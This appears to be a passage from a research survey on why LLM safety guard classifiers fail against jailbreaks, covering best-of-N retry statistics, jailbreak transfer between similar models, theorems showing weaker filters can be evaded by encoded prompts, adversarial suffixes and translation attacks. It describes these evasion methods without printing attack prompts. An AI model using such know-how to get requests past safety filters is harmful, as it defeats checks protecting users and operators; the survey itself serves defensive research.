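The results so far are mixed. Larger guards recognised disguised requests better when the attacks were fixed, but showed no reliable advantage against attackers who adapted. Some rankings reversed. In the test by Kang and colleagues, Granite Guardian had the highest average score of five guards on ordinary content but was the easiest to defeat. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such gaps, but each fits only some cases.

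### An attacker needs only one success

A test score describes how a guard does on average, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt gets past the guard with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 varied attempts, an attacker gets past a guard with a 1% miss rate 87% of the time. Halving the miss rate to 0.5% only lowers this to 63%. To limit the attacker's chance to 10%, the guard would need a miss rate of about 0.05%.

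Ordinary test sets are too small to confirm a rate that low. A guard that catches all 100 requests in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 200 attempts would almost always succeed. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a guard would have to catch about 6,000 harmful items without a miss. Guards that tie at 99% or 100% on a benchmark may therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying.

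Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are harder to get past a guard than others. Suppose that for one request in ten, a guard misses 10% of the variants, and for the rest it misses none. Its average miss rate is 1%, but an attacker with one request in mind has only about a 10% chance of succeeding in 200 attempts. An attacker who will settle for any harmful answer can switch to a new request each time, which brings the chance back to 87%.

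*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives formulas for both situations. When the attacker keeps retrying one request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller if more of the requests are very hard. If α is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts divides that chance by ten.

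*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in repeated attacks on frontier AI systems with 159 prompts from HarmBench. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, but the average over all prompts fell much more slowly because some were very hard. Some published averages do fall exponentially after many attempts, but Biroli suggests this may be an effect of small test sets, since the few hardest of 400 prompts determine the end of the curve. These studies attacked target models, but some requests are also harder than others for guards.

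Attackers benefit from adapting, because each failed attempt can guide the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range the probe gave to harmless text. When this happens, the miss rate on ordinary prompts can't be used to estimate p in the formula.

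This also helps explain why short suffixes found by an automated search could defeat guards of every size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible four-token suffixes. If only one in 10¹⁵ changed the guard's verdict, 100,000 of them would still work. Access to the guard's internals lets the search move towards those suffixes without trying every possible one. Because an attacker needs only one suffix that works, a larger guard may have fewer such weaknesses and still be defeated.

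The formula can't explain a reversed ranking, such as Llama Guard 2 doing worse than its predecessor against one-token suffixes, because a lower miss rate always reduces the attacker's chance of success. Repeated attempts also don't explain why Qwen3Guard did so badly on Young's new prompts, since each prompt counted only once.

### Weaknesses that models share

A guard built on the same kind of language model as its target may miss the very prompts that the target wrongly answers.

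*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Combining 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

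To measure how similar two models were, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal activations were closest to its own, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. They also tested, across all 380 ordered pairs of models, how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted success on the other.

No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The team also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. This raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42 for one pair, and jailbreaks transferred more often in all three pairs tested. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than the correlation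 alone.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, investigated where shared weaknesses come from. They gave 75 base models with 1 billion parameters the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and compared the models' results prompt by prompt:

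| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the data | 0.779 |

If guards behave the same way, one fine-tuned from the target's own base model would share the most weaknesses with it. Using a separately trained base model would reduce the overlap, even with the same training data. But models that shared neither a base model nor training data still had a correlation of 0.779, so much of the overlap would remain, partly because some jailbreaks work on almost every model. All of these models were small and trained to refuse requests, whereas guards label them.

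Greater capability might increase the overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability rose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they appear, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. None of the three studies tested jailbreaks.

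A guard with a lower miss rate could be less useful if it shares weaknesses with the target model. Suppose the target would answer 200 of 1,000 attack prompts. One guard misses 100 prompts, spread evenly across those the target would and wouldn't answer, so 20 attacks succeed. A stronger guard misses only 50, but the target would answer 30 of them, so 30 attacks succeed.

However, this explanation can't account for reversals in tests of the guard alone, such as those by Kang and colleagues and by Bassani and Sanchez. It also doesn't explain why ShieldGemma did worse than a prompted version of the Gemma model it came from. Despite their results, Angell and colleagues still recommend external classifiers, because safeguards trained into a model can fail when jailbreaks transfer from similar models.

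### Guards with less computing power than the target

A guard can't judge a prompt it doesn't understand, so an attacker can get a harmful request past it by writing the request in a form that the target model can work out but the guard can't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical result.

Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts, and it makes these assumptions:

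- The filter runs significantly faster than the target model.
- Its developers can send prompts to the target model and study the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when in use.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- There are puzzles that are quick to create but take a known, larger amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers commonly assume this, but nobody has proved it.

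Under these assumptions, there are target models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show that any released model is one of them. The team built a target model for the proof and acknowledges that its behaviour may be "contrived".

Ball and colleagues argue that the result still matters because an outside body that filters a model may not know what is inside it. They also point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

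A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters with more computing power than the target model. Working out the harm in an answer may take far longer than writing the answer did. One of the team's examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The team says that an output filter is trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognise in the text, so the theorem has little bearing on guards that look for plainly dangerous instructions.

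*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball et al., 2026), in its ICLR version, concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Its proof supports a narrower claim, that no filter much weaker than the model it protects can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. The proof doesn't show how often weaker filters fail in practice or that equally powerful ones would succeed. Anthropic's guards, for example, stopped most fixed attacks even though they ran on a smaller model than the one they protected.

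The published version also includes a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the original prompts and between 66% and 88% of the encoded versions. This shows that encoding can get prompts past a guard, but simple codes are much weaker than the cryptography in the proof. The guard may have missed the encoded prompts because it lacked training on codes, rather than the computing power to read them.

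Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the result as covering all filter-based systems, including future ones, which is more than the theorems prove. The article also reports a follow-up attack that succeeded against several commercial chatbots. Ball and colleagues describe the safeguards it defeated as part of the models themselves, so the attack didn't directly test separate guards.

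### Later work on the limits of filtering

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested whether more computation could eliminate harmful answers by letting filters make more queries before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. But most of the filters relied on simple rules such as keyword scores, and the team also measured harm with keywords. More queries can't enable a keyword filter to interpret a disguised request, so the remaining harm doesn't show a limit on guard models in general.

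*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves a different kind of limit, which applies however much computing power a guard has. Some policies are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can apply them correctly in every case. One example is a rule against any program that would eventually take a certain action, because no algorithm can always predict whether a program will do so. If a target model can produce any finite text, every guard for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes could still be extremely rare in use, since the proof sets no minimum average error rate. A guard can still enforce some policies exactly, including any fixed policy on outputs of limited length.

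Ball and colleagues' theorem on input filters also does not rule out safeguards that read the target model's internal activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss useful information in those activations. Anthropic's final system uses that information, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe showed that access to activations doesn't guarantee robustness.

The input-filter theorem is a reason to make guards stronger, though people often cite it against using guards, because its proof depends on the guard having less computing power than the model it protects. The theorem doesn't explain why guards of the same size differ so much, or why a guard fails when someone adds a meaningless suffix to a request it can read.

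### Where greater capability helps

Capability should matter most when a guard has to interpret a disguised request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested this by translating requests to AI agents into other languages. Every guard whose detection fell significantly had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Among guards with 12 billion or more, the only significant changes were increases in false alarms. Some small guards also raised more false alarms, so size did not strictly separate the two effects. But an attacker benefits from lost detection, not from the larger guards' extra false alarms, which are a problem for operators and harmless users.

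Several of the earlier comparisons suggest the same conclusion. They include Mariaccia and colleagues' test of general-purpose models, Anthropic's comparison of five guard sizes, Wu and Wei's tests of probes and, after accounting for false alarms, Bassani and Sanchez's results for requests hidden in programming tasks.

A more capable guard could make better use of a whole conversation, but it can't assess parts it never receives. This is why Anthropic had one guard read the prompt and answer together.

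There is less evidence that capability helps a guard judge a person's intent. A security consultant and a criminal might ask the same question, and the text may not reveal which of them wrote it. When the wording contains clues, training can matter more than size, as Karne's retraining of Qwen3Guard showed.

Most of the evidence that more capable guards are more robust comes from fixed attacks. Against adaptive attacks, larger models were not consistently more robust in FAR.AI's controlled experiment or in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, and the GPT-4o guard in Kang and colleagues' test was not robust despite its general capability.

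### How the explanations fit the cases

Five results from the earlier comparisons show where each explanation works best:

| Result | Explanation that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 requests got past Llama Guard 3 in at least one of 84 jailbreak prompts | An attacker needs only one success | A few very effective prompts may account for most of the misses |
| Llama Guard blocked 30% of attack prompts but barely reduced successful attacks on Llama-3 | Shared weaknesses | The blocked prompts may have been easy for any model to refuse |
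| Guards couldn't decode requests that many general-purpose models can read | The guard understands less than the target | The guards may only have lacked training on codes |
| Qwen3Guard caught 90% of public harmful prompts but about a third of new ones | Gaps in training | The new prompts were also harder |
| Llama Guard 2 beat its predecessor on plain requests but did much worse with a one-token suffix | Gaps in training | The underlying model changed too |

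The last two results have to be explained by what the guards learned. A developer can raise a guard's test score by training it on more prompts like those in the test. The guard may then rely on blunt wording or a familiar jailbreak format, and fail when an attacker changes either one. Fomin's experiment with unfamiliar datasets supports this explanation.

Differences in training could also explain why WildGuard resisted Kang and colleagues' adaptive attack much better than guards with similar scores on ordinary content. Its developers designed it to handle jailbreaks. General capability affects how much a guard can learn from its training, but the examples and labels determine which distinctions it learns to make.

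Even after a guard is trained, attackers still have the advantage of being able to try again. For example, training Granite Guardian on automatically found suffixes gave it little protection once the search could use four tokens.
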